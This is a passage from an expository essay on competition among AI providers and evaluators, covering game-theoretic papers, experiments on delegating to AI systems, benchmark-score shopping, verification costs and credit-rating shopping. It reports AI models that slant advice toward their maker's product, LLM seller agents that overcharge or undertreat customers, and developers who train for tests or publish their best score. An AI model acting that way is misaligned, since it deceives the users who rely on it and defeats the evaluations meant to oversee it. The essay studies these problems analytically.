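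The biases cancel because the makers want different things. Suppose instead that some patients need no drug, and that both makers gain 8 from any prescription. Averaging doesn't remove this shared bias, and the closest mixture is still off by 4. The theorems only limit the user's loss to twice that error, so they guarantee the doctor just 2 out of a possible 10, less than a wrong drug is worth. Monitoring firms could have either kind of bias. If each has ties to a different AI developer, their biases may cancel when a hospital compares those developers' products. If they all hope for repeat business from the same developers, they share a bias towards leniency, and the theorems give no reason to expect competition to remove it.

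Biases can also cancel by chance. If developers all aim at the user's values and miss in independent ways, the average of enough models comes close to those values. By the paper's formula, 415 models are enough for ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Well-chosen weights can do better than a plain average. In one test, a language model rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a baseline prompt, which stood for the user, and under 100 rewordings, which stood for the providers. The best weighted mixture of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. With movie ratings the reduction was 71% to 75%, while the plain average did worse than the best single rater. But rewording a prompt produces a different kind of disagreement than a commercial interest does, so these tests are weak evidence about whether sellers' biases cancel.

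### Why an evaluation period disciplines providers

In Collina and colleagues' best-AI selection game, the user evaluates every provider's model and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. A hospital that runs a trial and signs with one vendor does much the same.

Suppose 60% of the doctor's patients need drug A, and the models can identify them but she cannot. Without advice she prescribes A to everyone, which is worth 7.6 on average. Honest advice would raise this to 10. If maker A were the only provider, its model would recommend A every time, because that earns the maker 15.6 per patient, compared with 14.8 under honest advice.

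Maker B, however, would receive 13.2 if the doctor got honest advice and receives only 7.6 when every patient gets A, so it can gain by releasing an honest model. The doctor's evaluation shows that maker A's model is worth 7.6 to her and the honest one is worth 10, so she switches to maker B's.

The same thing happens at any other outcome that gives the doctor less than 10. The makers' average payoff is always 4 above hers, so their combined payoff is then below 28. Under honest advice they would get 14.8 and 13.2, which add up to 28. At least one maker is therefore getting less than it would under honest advice and has a reason to switch, so the market can settle only where the doctor gets 10.

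The general proof has the same steps. Let U* be what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider, and suppose the providers are in a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own rule.

1. Suppose the user gets less than U* − 2ε.
2. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is within ε of her utility, apart from the constant, so it is below U* − ε.
3. If any one provider adopted the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use, she would choose it and get U*. The weighted average would then be at least U* − ε.
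4. The average has risen, so at least one provider is better off after the switch. That provider could have gained by switching alone, which contradicts the equilibrium.

She therefore gets at least U* − 2ε in every equilibrium. It doesn't matter which provider switches, because she then deals with that provider alone and the outcome is the same.

The paper's other two main results let the user consult all the models before she acts. One gives the same guarantee of U* − 2ε, provided that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action. She would then act the same way whichever provider had informed her. The other result allows her to make mistakes. She reports her honest estimates in each round of conversation, then picks better actions more often than worse ones, without always picking the best. This randomness lowers her utility only slightly, but the result also requires a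 long conversation and a particular kind of overlap between her information and the providers'. With two actions and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives 60 trillion rounds to bring the error in her estimates below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Varied biases do not help if providers ignore each other. In another example from the paper, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers acquittal. Their payoffs add up to hers, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half the guilty ones too. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, the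 same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing from either lawyer. It would be 2 if she knew the truth.

Collina and colleagues also simulated markets with up to six providers that responded to one another, and computed the equilibria. The user never did worse than the guarantee, often did better, and in most cases gained significantly when a second provider entered.

### One model for everyone, or one for each user

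Real providers serve many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to this case. In the personalised version, a provider can commit to a different rule for each user, as the provider of a chatbot that remembers its users might. In the anonymous version, it must offer everyone the same rule, as the developer of a freely downloadable model does.

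The Weak Market Alignment condition requires, first, that each provider's utility be, up to a small error, a weighted sum of terms, one for each user, where each term depends only on that user's action and the facts. Second, each user's utility must be close to a non-negative mixture of the providers' terms for her. A provider may therefore want one user to be well informed and another to stay ignorant. Only some providers in the market need to meet the condition.

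With personalised models, this is enough to ensure that in every equilibrium each user gets nearly what a perfectly aligned provider could give her using the information those providers have in common. The argument from the selection game applies to each user separately, because a provider can improve one user's model without changing anyone else's.

With one anonymous model, the same condition can leave everyone with almost nothing. The paper's counterexample is abstract, but two investors who want to know which of 200 shares will rise can illustrate it. A correct pick is worth 1, staying out of the market is worth 0.01, and a wrong pick is worth nothing. Two providers know which share will rise. The first gains 1/3 if investor 1 picks correctly and 2/3 if investor 2 stays out. The second has the opposite preferences.

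If both providers stay silent, both investors stay out, because staying out gives each of them 0.01 and a random guess is worth only 0.005. Each provider then gets 2/3. If the first provider reveals the answer, both investors pick correctly because they read the same model, so this provider gains 1/3 from investor 1 but loses 2/3 from investor 2. Partial disclosure also fails because the investors always respond alike. Neither provider will reveal the answer first, so each investor gets 0.01 instead of 1. With personalised models, the first provider would tell investor 1, the second would tell investor 2, and both investors would get 1.

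Strong Market Alignment rules this out. It requires each provider's utility to be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user must have positive weight with at least one provider. No provider then gains from a user's ignorance. If a provider can reveal everything it knows, doing so is best for all users at once, and every user does well in every equilibrium, even with anonymous models. If full disclosure is impossible, a provider can use the first round of conversation to ask what kind of user it has, then tailor the remaining rounds to the answer. Users have no reason to lie, and using up a round this way loses little if one round matters little.

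This repair assumes away much of the original problem, because a single provider that put positive weight on every user and could reveal everything would reveal it even without competitors. Competition mainly helps when different providers care about different users.

The arrival of a new user can also undo the anonymous guarantee. In the paper's example, one provider serves one user, who gets 1 for matching her action to the facts and 2/3 for abstaining. The provider's payoff rises with hers, so it tells her the truth. Then a second user arrives, and the provider wants this user to abstain. The provider would now get 1/4 from telling the truth and 2/3 from staying silent, so it stays silent, and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee whoever arrives.

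Collina and colleagues tested whether the conditions are realistic using OpinionQA, a dataset of people's and language models' answers to American opinion polls. Demographic groups represented the users, and language models represented the providers. Mixtures of models matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. Some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups the very conservative were the hardest.

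Strong Market Alignment had a 30% to 40% larger fitting error, and the anonymous guarantee also divides that error by the weight that the most favourable provider puts on a user. With the best single model, the least favoured group had a weight of about one seventh, so the guarantee allowed a loss of up to 14 times the error. An error of 0.05 would allow a loss of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the worst single model, the weight was below one ten-thousandth, though adding one or two models raised it greatly.

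These tests measure average error, whereas the theorems depend on the worst case. The language models were also answering survey questions, not competing for users or selling products. The results make it plausible that a varied set of models covers a range of opinions, but this is a weaker claim than saying that vendors' financial interests offset one another.

### When a larger choice makes users worse off

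In the theorems of Collina and colleagues, any relevant provider can adopt the rule that serves a user best. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) instead studies platforms that must each choose one model from a fixed pool. Each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest for her, and a platform earns its share of users multiplied by its model's score for them.

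Their example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, so the first group gets 0.90, the second gets 0.80 and average welfare is 0.85. Neither platform would gain by copying the other. The platform with model 1 earns 0.45 and would earn about 0.41 if both used model 2.

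When a third model joins the pool, both platforms adopt it, and average welfare falls to 0.84. The platform that had used model 1 earns 0.42 instead of 0.45, and the other earns 0.42 instead of 0.40. The pool is larger, but the platforms now offer users only one model between them instead of two. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with image generators, where a strong new model that closely resembled the existing leader made the platforms more alike.

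The loss depends on each platform offering a single model. If a platform could offer the whole pool and match each user with the model that suits her, it would keep more users and serve each better, so a larger pool could not lower welfare. Tailoring would help users in this market too, because they can all tell which platform suits them. Wei and colleagues also consider users who choose with some randomness, but they still measure welfare by the best platform available to each group, so their measure excludes the harm to a user who picks the wrong one.

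### When one user cannot run the evaluation

The selection game disciplines providers because the user notices an honest model and switches to it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume she uses the models optimally and draws correct conclusions from what she learns. In their second result, the user makes mistakes only when choosing an action, and still understands perfectly what the models' answers imply. Neither of their papers analyses a user who cannot evaluate the models, but the drug example can be extended to cover one.

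Suppose a naive clinic picks one of the two makers' models at random and follows its recommendations. Maker B would not gain any clinics by making its model honest, so its model recommends B to every patient, which earns the maker 14.4 per patient instead of 13.2. Maker A's model recommends A to everyone. The clinic gets 6.4 from maker B's model or 7.6 from maker A's, an average of 7. A wary clinic does better by ignoring both models and prescribing A to everyone, which gets it 7.6. It avoids the naive clinic's loss but gains nothing from the models' information. A hospital that can evaluate the models still gets 10.

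Informed hospitals do not protect naive clinics here, even if each maker must offer everyone the same model. Suppose both models start out honest, and then maker B's model begins to recommend B every time. The hospitals switch to maker A's honest model and prescribe as before, so maker B loses nothing on them and gains on the clinics. This is true even if 99 users in 100 are hospitals. The theorems leave out fees, which made a client's departure costly in the worked model.

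Charging a fee restores the protection. Suppose each maker earns 1.2 per patient in fees, and half of its clients are hospitals. If maker B slants its model, it gains 1.2 per patient at the clinics but loses 1.2 per patient at the hospitals that leave, so the two cancel and it has no reason to slant. Maker A would gain only 0.8 per patient at the clinics, less than it would lose in fees, so it also stays honest.

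Personalised models remove this protection, as tailored service did in the worked model. The hospitals still get 10, but the naive clinics again get an average of 7.

Tailoring has opposite effects in the two settings because it separates users. In the investors' example, a provider that wants to keep one investor ignorant has to keep both ignorant, so the connection between them does harm. Every investor can recognise a good model, so neither loses protection when they are separated. With hospitals and clinics, by contrast, the connection protects the clinics.

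Collina and colleagues compare their result to a 1988 finding by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives that competing firms drive prices down to cost when they set a separate price for each customer. Both results depend on customers comparing offers. Collina and colleagues also cite research in which a single adviser who can speak privately to each listener exploits them one by one, and they show that competition prevents this. A clinic that cannot compare models in effect has only one adviser.

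Even a hospital that can run an evaluation needs the model to stay the same afterwards. Collina and colleagues justify assuming this commitment by the expense of training a new model, but they expect that AI agents which change over time may need a theory that doesn't assume it. In the drug example, each maker wants its own drug prescribed to every patient, so if it were not bound to the rule the hospital tested, its recommendations would carry no information. The hospital would then be back at 7.6, the same as the wary clinic.

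A hospital could publish its evaluation for clinics to use. This would work well if every client received the same model, but if the provider personalises its models, the result describes only the hospital's version. To evaluate a clinic's version, someone would have to run the test from the clinic's own account without the provider knowing it was a test.

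## Experiments on choosing AI systems whose quality is hidden

The models in the last two sections mostly assume that buyers draw sound conclusions from what they can see. Recent experiments tested this with people and with AI agents, and buyers often used their information poorly. The experiments provide more evidence about such mistakes than about sorting, because none of them compares how informed and uninformed buyers fare in the same market.

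### People choosing from a pool of AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%, far worse than guessing. Participants found out after each decision whether the answer was right, but the pool of systems then changed, so they couldn't stay with one that had answered correctly.

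Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and participants did not know how many. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for one in three poor systems, so a low label always meant that a system was poor, but a high label did not guarantee that it was good. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 people chose from nine poor systems and one good one, and saw both accuracy and the quality of the training data, which together identified the good system with certainty.

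| Poor systems in ten | Chance that a random pick is right | Chance that a random pick with a high label is right | Share of decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

*Chances calculated from the design. The last column combines participants with and without labels.*

Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. At that accuracy, participants should have delegated everything when three systems were poor, delegated only with the help of labels when six were, and delegated nothing when nine were. (The payoffs that Erlei and colleagues report for three and nine poor systems don't quite match their design, but they imply the same choices.) Participants delegated less as the number of poor systems rose, but they adjusted much too little. Those without labels overestimated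 the number of poor systems when it was three and underestimated it when it was six or nine. Thirty rounds of feedback barely corrected these estimates.

The accuracy label had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but it improved their choice of system. With three poor systems, the label cut the odds of picking a poor one by about 91%, and participants got 1.2 more decisions right in every ten. With six, the odds fell by about 60% and the gain was 0.8. With nine, the odds fell by about 55%, but the gain was only 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance.

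Much of this decline follows from the share of systems that are poor. When nine systems are poor, three of the four high labels belong to poor systems, so even someone who understands the labels perfectly will usually pick a poor one. The labels could still have discouraged participants from delegating at all, but did not. Similarly, a badge that some careless monitoring firms also earn would help clinics most where careful firms are already common.

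Full information helped participants much more. With nine poor systems, those who could identify the good one got three more decisions right in every ten than those who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and earned on average 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as explanations, but did not test them. Across the experiment, people who knew the tasks better or felt more drawn to technology delegated less.

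The sellers in this experiment couldn't change their prices, improve their systems or manipulate the labels. The informed and uninformed participants also chose from separate pools, so the results show how much information helps a buyer, but not whether the two groups would sort themselves among different sellers or whether one group would protect the other.

### Language models as sellers and buyers

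Sellers do respond in two studies of credence goods, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). Both use the same market, in which four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. A cure is worth 10. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. The sellers post a price for each treatment, and customers then choose a seller or stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

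Without rules, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Customers who expect this will pay no more than 3, which leaves them an average gain of 2. A liability rule requires the seller to cure every customer. Competition then brings the price down to 5, and customers gain 5.

Under verifiability, the seller has to charge for the treatment it gave, so customers can work out its incentives from its prices. A seller that charges 3 and 7 earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to cheat. One that charges 3 and 6 earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so it will give everyone the cheap one. Customers gain an average of 2 under the second price list, compared with 5 under the first, even though the second looks better.

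When language models played both buyers and sellers in Erlei's study, no transaction succeeded in markets without liability. The model sellers priced aggressively and chose to cheat, and the model customers stayed away. Telling the sellers to take others' gains into account reduced the cheating. Markets with human buyers and sellers did much better, because people were more honest and more trusting than the theory of selfish sellers predicts.

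When people bought from model sellers, total gains were generally lower than in all-human markets, but the model sellers earned more than human sellers had, so customers were worse off. In one version with verifiability, the models had data from earlier human markets. They set the prices that theory recommends and attracted more customers, but gave many of them too little treatment. Those prices have equal margins, which remove a seller's reason to cheat but don't prevent cheating, so a customer who read them correctly could still end up with a dishonest seller.

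Erlei and Meub ran the market with GPT-5.1 on both sides, in 50 one-off markets per condition and 15 repeated markets of 16 rounds each. They also varied the goals they gave the sellers. The one-off markets largely collapsed unless there was liability or the sellers were instructed to maximise everyone's combined gains. Sellers with those instructions attracted customers by charging ruinously low prices.

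In the repeated markets, prices fell and most customers eventually took part, but sellers without instructions to consider others kept cheating. Sellers told to dislike unequal outcomes almost never gave customers too little treatment but often gave them too much. Verifiability did no better than having no rules, because the model customers focused on low prices and ignored the margins. Letting customers recognise sellers they had used before had only small and inconsistent effects.

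GPT-5.1 had answered every comprehension question about the market correctly, so it understood the rules, but it did not work out what they would lead sellers to do. A clinic that hopes an AI purchasing agent will make it an informed buyer could have the same problem. If a monitoring firm charges so little for investigating suspicious patterns that it loses money each time, an agent that compares fees might choose it, even though the loss gives the firm a reason to avoid investigating. A newer model might notice the problem, but testing whether it understands the contract would not show whether it does.

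Of these studies, another of Erlei's experiments comes closest to showing sorting. Human sellers could let a language model make their pricing and treatment decisions, and in some versions they could also choose its objective. Most sellers used the model, and the objectives they chose most often were self-interest and maximising combined gains. When customers could see the objective, they moved away from human sellers and self-interested models to sellers whose models took others' gains into account. Total gains were larger in these markets than in all-human ones, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives were hidden.

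Customers in that experiment distinguished good sellers from bad ones, but they all had the same information, so there were no separate informed and uninformed groups. They could also trust that the model used the disclosed objective. A monitoring firm could publish the instructions it gives its AI, but a client would need someone to confirm that the deployed system uses them.

### Why accurate choices can lead to higher prices

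Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, tested whether an AI buyer is good at comparing complicated fees. In a simulated market, two sellers offer subscriptions with setup charges, usage fees, allowances and credits. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and describes its fees plainly, in a different order, or in units that need converting. The buyer can see all the terms, so the only difficulty is working out what they add up to.

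Ning tested several versions of a buyer that used Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the standard version, the model read the contracts and chose one. In the calculator version, it wrote a formula for each contract's total cost, and a program did the arithmetic and picked the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model received the correct totals but made the choice itself.

| Version of the buyer | Best option chosen | Buyer's gain after sellers respond | Sellers' combined profit |
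|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, short reasoning | 33% | −31.0 | 89.8 |
| Standard, longer reasoning | 58% | −1.1 | 53.3 |
| Calculator | 84% | 32.9 | 49.4 |
| Correct totals disclosed | 69% | 53.1 | 34.9 |

*Gains and profits in simulation units, for the equilibrium that is worst for the buyer.*

The first column of results covers 48 scenarios and all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices, each counted equally. By this measure, the calculator version was also better for the buyer's finances, with an average gain of 31.4 compared with 26.5 for disclosure. But sellers would not choose every combination equally often, so Ning calculated correlated equilibria, which are patterns of choices that neither seller could profit from abandoning. In these equilibria, disclosure was better by about 20.

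The calculator's remaining mistakes help explain the reversal. In one scenario, the first contract costs 166.8 for a service worth 288, which leaves the buyer with 121.2, and the second costs 288 for a service worth 348, which leaves 60. The model's formulas omitted some charges and put the costs at 129 and 162, so the program chose the second contract even though its arithmetic was correct.

Mistakes like this can make a markup profitable. When a seller's rival used a markup of 4 and reordered terms, the seller earned 28.2 against the calculator buyer by doing the same and 20.4 by dropping the markup. Against a buyer with the correct totals, it earned most with no markup and a plain description. The more accurate buyer therefore faced higher prices. Disclosure increased the buyer's gain by about 20 units, of which about 14.5 came from the sellers' profits.

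Disclosure's lead over the calculator is uncertain. When Ning fixed the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tried them on the other 16, disclosure kept an advantage of 25.5, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 42.1. But recalculating the equilibrium on resampled scenarios gave differences from −13.3 to 33.8, so the calculator might do better with other scenarios. The study also provided the totals free and without errors, which isn't possible to guarantee in a real disclosure scheme. It does show that testing a purchasing agent on a fixed set of offers can't establish how well its users will do once sellers adapt to the agent.

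Buyers in Ning's study could rely on the disclosed totals when choosing, whereas a poor system in Erlei and colleagues' experiment could carry a high accuracy label. A clinic could use a similarly reliable total for the full yearly cost of a monitoring contract, but it would still need separate evidence of how carefully the firm works. Ning's study doesn't test for this, because its sellers differ in price and type of service but have no hidden quality. Each of its markets also has only one kind of buyer, so the study measures mistakes and their effect on prices but not how buyers sort.

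### When a test score is the buyer's only guide

Buyers who can't judge an AI system themselves may rely on its benchmark scores. Many people worry that developers train their systems for the test, and keeping the questions private is one remedy. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this remedy by simulating six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, every decision followed fixed rules. In others, language models decided for the developers, funders and regulator. For each of 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a system's score and the satisfaction of customers whose needs resembled what the benchmark tested.

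In the runs with language models, moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on these three widened in all ten runs. In the rule-based runs, the gap changed in the same direction as in the language model runs on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

The gaps widened because the private tests also weighted skills differently. Suppose a model scores 40 on medical knowledge and 60 on reasoning. It would score 47 on a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. If the private version weights knowledge at 45% and reasoning at 55%, the score rises to 51, although the model is no better at medicine. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, the consistent pattern disappeared.

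In the simulation, the change in weights represents several effects, including memorised questions, so we can't tell from the results which of them would matter in practice. Dave and colleagues also assigned the customers' needs by judgement. When they measured satisfaction only for customers with a strong interest in safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. Making a test private could therefore make its score a better guide for some principals and a worse one for others.

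In a smaller experiment, the evaluator depended on developers' money. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score, and paying customers learned early what new tests would reward. Under this business model, market concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, was 0.041 higher on average in 30 rule-based runs but 0.029 lower in two runs with language models. Dave and colleagues consider neither effect established. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly in both language-model runs, as critics of such evaluators would expect, but two runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

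The simulated customers differ in how much they trust leaderboards, so a similar simulation could be used to study sorting. However, the main results average over these customers, so they show when scores mislead but not whether the most trusting customers end up with worse developers.

### What it costs to become informed

In the worked model, a buyer could pay a fixed cost to learn which vendors were careful. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) measures something close to that cost. A team starts with one AI model's draft answers and can either keep them or use the answers of another model that has reviewed them. To choose, the team buys verified answers to some of the questions.

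A model's own test score can be a poor predictor of how well it reviews another model's answers. In one comparison, two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct. One reviewer raised the number of correct answers to 813, while the other lowered it to 762. The worse reviewer corrected slightly more errors than the better one, 98 against 93, but it made 122 correct answers wrong, compared with 66 for the better one.

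Bui and Mai's method skips checking answers that can't affect the choice. If all the candidates give the same answer to a question, checking it can't help the team choose between them. Suppose two reviewers disagree on only two questions, and checking one puts the first reviewer ahead by one. The second reviewer can then do no better than tie, so the team can choose the first without checking the other question. More generally, the team can stop once no rival could finish ahead by more than a chosen margin, even if every unchecked answer favoured that rival.

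With a margin of one percentage point, the method needed an average of 223 verified answers for a set of 700 multiple-choice questions, compared with 599 when checking in random order. If the team had known in advance which questions would decide the choice, 145 would have been enough. On 256 questions about numerical tables, where the candidates disagreed more often, the method needed 157. It used extra questions with known answers to set the order of checking, but without them it needed only two more verified answers on the multiple-choice set.

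The cost of checking weighs more heavily on small buyers. Suppose a clinician can verify one decision by a message-sorting agent for $20, and a buyer needs 223 verified decisions to choose a monitor. The total of $4,460 is less than half a cent per message for a hospital that handles a million messages a year, but about 45 cents per message for a clinic that handles 10,000. Checking could therefore be worthwhile for the hospital and not for the clinic, even if the two are equally competent.

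The hospital could help the clinic by sharing its evidence. Bui and Mai prove that finding the evidence for a choice can cost far more than presenting it. They describe cases with 𝑛 unresolved questions in which buying one answer can settle the choice, but a team that doesn't know which answer to buy may need (𝑛 + 1)/2 purchases on average. With 99 questions, that is 50 purchases instead of one. After doing the search, the hospital could pass the short proof to the clinic. The clinic wouldn't have to worry that the hospital had shown only convenient answers, because the proof holds whatever the unchecked answers are. It would still need to trust the answers it was shown and know that the questions resembled its own cases.

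Even a valid proof covers only the questions in the audited set. On 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, the candidates chosen by the method got 79.7% right, compared with 76.8% for those chosen by their own test scores. On new numerical questions, the two groups did equally well. Bui and Mai's reviewers also have no stake in being chosen, whereas a monitoring firm that knew which cases a client would check could work carefully on those and neglect the rest. The study contains no market, so it measures what it takes to avoid a mistake but does not test sorting.

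Choosing the better of two reviewers also doesn't show that either is good enough. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing the figures in 48 reports on Singapore's electricity demand. The figures differed in only five reports, and checking those five proved that the two methods were tied. Bui and Mai then checked the other 43 and found that each method was right in only eight of the 48.

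## Credit ratings and AI leaderboards: choosing which score to publish

Companies and banks that borrow by selling bonds, known as issuers, pay rating agencies to judge how likely they are to repay. Investors rely on the ratings but don't hire the agencies. The issuer therefore pays for its own oversight, like an AI developer that pays for an evaluation and shows customers the result. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when photocopiers spread and investors could copy ratings instead of buying them.

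*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) describes how issuers dealt with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency typically earned its fee only if the issuer published its rating, so an issuer could approach several agencies and pay for the rating it liked. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted that this happened a lot and that the market never learned which agencies had looked at a deal and lost it. A few clients also supplied most of the work. In a sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), 12 banks and other arrangers brought in 80% of the business.

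### How much the best score overstates quality

Shopping misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose a product has true quality q, and each agency's score is q plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is correct in the long run, so the bias comes from the second part. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and a normal variable centred on zero lies √(2/π) standard deviations from zero on average. Half the distance therefore averages

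½ × √2 σ × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

The highest of three scores overstates quality by about 0.85σ on average. The higher score in any pair overstates it by 0.56σ on average, so the higher scores from all three pairs overstate it by a total of 3 × 0.56σ. The top score is the higher one in two of those pairs, and the middle score is the higher one in the third. Since the middle score is right on average, the total equals twice the top score's bias.

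| Scores obtained | Average overstatement if only the best appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |

Suppose an AI agent's true quality is 70, and its scores vary around that value with a standard deviation (σ) of 5. If its developer obtains three scores and publishes the best, the published score averages 74.2. A better agent, with a true quality of 73, will look worse on average if it is scored only once.

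A hospital that knows the developer picked the best of three scores can subtract 4.2 from the published one. The extra testing may even help the hospital, because the higher of two scores, once corrected, has a standard deviation of 0.83σ, compared with σ for a single score and 0.71σ for the average of both. The harm comes from not knowing how many scores the developer obtained. If wary hospitals assume that every developer obtained ten, they subtract 1.54σ from everyone, and a developer that ran one test gets too little credit, which it can most easily fix by shopping for scores too.

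The overstatement is smaller if the agencies share data or methods, because their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the higher of two scores overstates quality by only 0.28σ on average. But the agencies then tend to make the same mistakes, which comparing their scores won't reveal.

### Why complicated products invite shopping

An issuer does not always gain by hiding a low rating. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that can obtain private ratings from two honest agencies before deciding which to publish. Hiding the lower rating makes the bond look more valuable, but publishing both reduces investors' uncertainty, and they pay more when they face less risk.

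If we ignore interest and the publication fee, their price formula implies that the issuer publishes the lower rating only if it is above the price the bond would sell for with the higher rating alone. Suppose investors expect a bond to be worth 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and would pay 90 for it without a rating. Each rating's error also has a standard deviation of 10. If the higher rating is 104, the bond sells for 97 with only that rating. Adding a rating of 99 would raise the price to 97.7, so the issuer would publish both, but adding a rating of 91 would lower the price to 95, so the issuer would hide it.

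Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one that agencies find hard to rate (a larger σ). Ratings of a more complex asset differ more, so the issuer has more to gain from choosing between them. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that this explains why bias became a concern only decades after issuers began paying for ratings. Structured products, which pool many loans and divide the income among investors, are harder to rate than ordinary bonds. Sales of one kind, collateralised debt obligations built from other structured products, rose from less than $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

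In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, however, ratings bias grows with an asset's complexity over most of the range, then vanishes when issuers stop buying ratings. When an asset is very simple, a second rating is hardly worth buying because it will match the first. When an asset is extremely complex, investors give ratings so little weight that the issuer may not buy any. An issuer that can hide ratings may also make its product more complex to get a wider spread of ratings to choose from, whereas one that has to publish them all would prefer a simple product.

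More agencies can only make the bias worse or leave it the same, since they give the issuer more scores to choose from. If competition makes preliminary ratings cheaper, issuers may collect more of them.

This argument assumes that investors don't correct for missing ratings. If they understood when issuers hide ratings, they would treat a missing one as bad news, and issuers would eventually publish every rating. Skreta and Veldkamp defend the assumption on the grounds that investors' experience came mainly from simple assets, for which ratings had been reliable. Buyers of AI systems may trust scores for a similar reason, because the systems change faster than buyers can learn how well past scores predicted performance.

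### When honest agencies stop being honest

Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that agencies report truthfully. In their model, an agency receives a private signal about whether a bond is good or bad, and investors punish it if the bond defaults and they learn that it lied. Unlike sophisticated investors, naive investors don't understand the agency's incentives, and they keep the opinion they started with if no rating appears.

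In a made-up example, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad. It pays 100, or nothing if it defaults. Good bonds never default, and half of the bad ones do. The agency's signal is right 90% of the time. The bond is worth 75 before any rating, 95 after a good signal and 55 after a bad one. Each investor buys two units if persuaded that the bond is good, and one otherwise.

Without a rating, the issuer earns 75 per investor. If the agency praises every bond, sophisticated investors ignore the rating and don't buy, but naive investors buy two units at 95 each. When 60% of investors are naive, the issuer earns 114 per investor, so it will pay up to 39 per investor for the rating. When 80% are naive, it earns 152 and will pay up to 77.

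An agency that calls a bad bond good has a 45% chance of being exposed by a default. If exposure would cost it 150 in future profits, the expected loss is 67.5. Inflating the rating gains the agency more than that only when over 75% of investors are naive, so below that share it reports honestly. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in booms, when more investors buy without checking and agencies run less risk of exposure.

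Adding a second agency leaves each agency with less to gain by inflating its rating, because a second favourable rating adds much less to the price than the first. But it also lets the issuer choose which rating to publish. When two honest agencies disagree, the issuer publishes the good rating and hides the bad one, and naive investors pay 95 for bonds worth 75.

| Share of investors who are naive | One agency | Two agencies |
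|---|---|---|
| 60% | Honest; naive investors lose nothing | Honest; each naive investor loses 7 |
| 80% | Inflates; each naive investor loses 40 | Honest; each naive investor loses 17 |

*Average losses, if each agency has 150 in future profits at stake.*

In the top row, adding a second honest agency makes naive investors worse off, which is Bolton and colleagues' most surprising result. In the bottom row it helps them, because a single agency would have lied. This benefit depends on each agency still having future business valuable enough to protect. If competition cut the value of that business below about 16, both agencies would praise every bond and each naive investor would lose 49.

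Sophisticated investors in this market use the same rating agencies as naive ones and get no better ratings. They protect themselves by refusing to buy at inflated prices. The two groups therefore buy different bonds, and the difference in quality shows up as losses on the bonds that only naive investors wanted.

### Certifiers, and who should pay them

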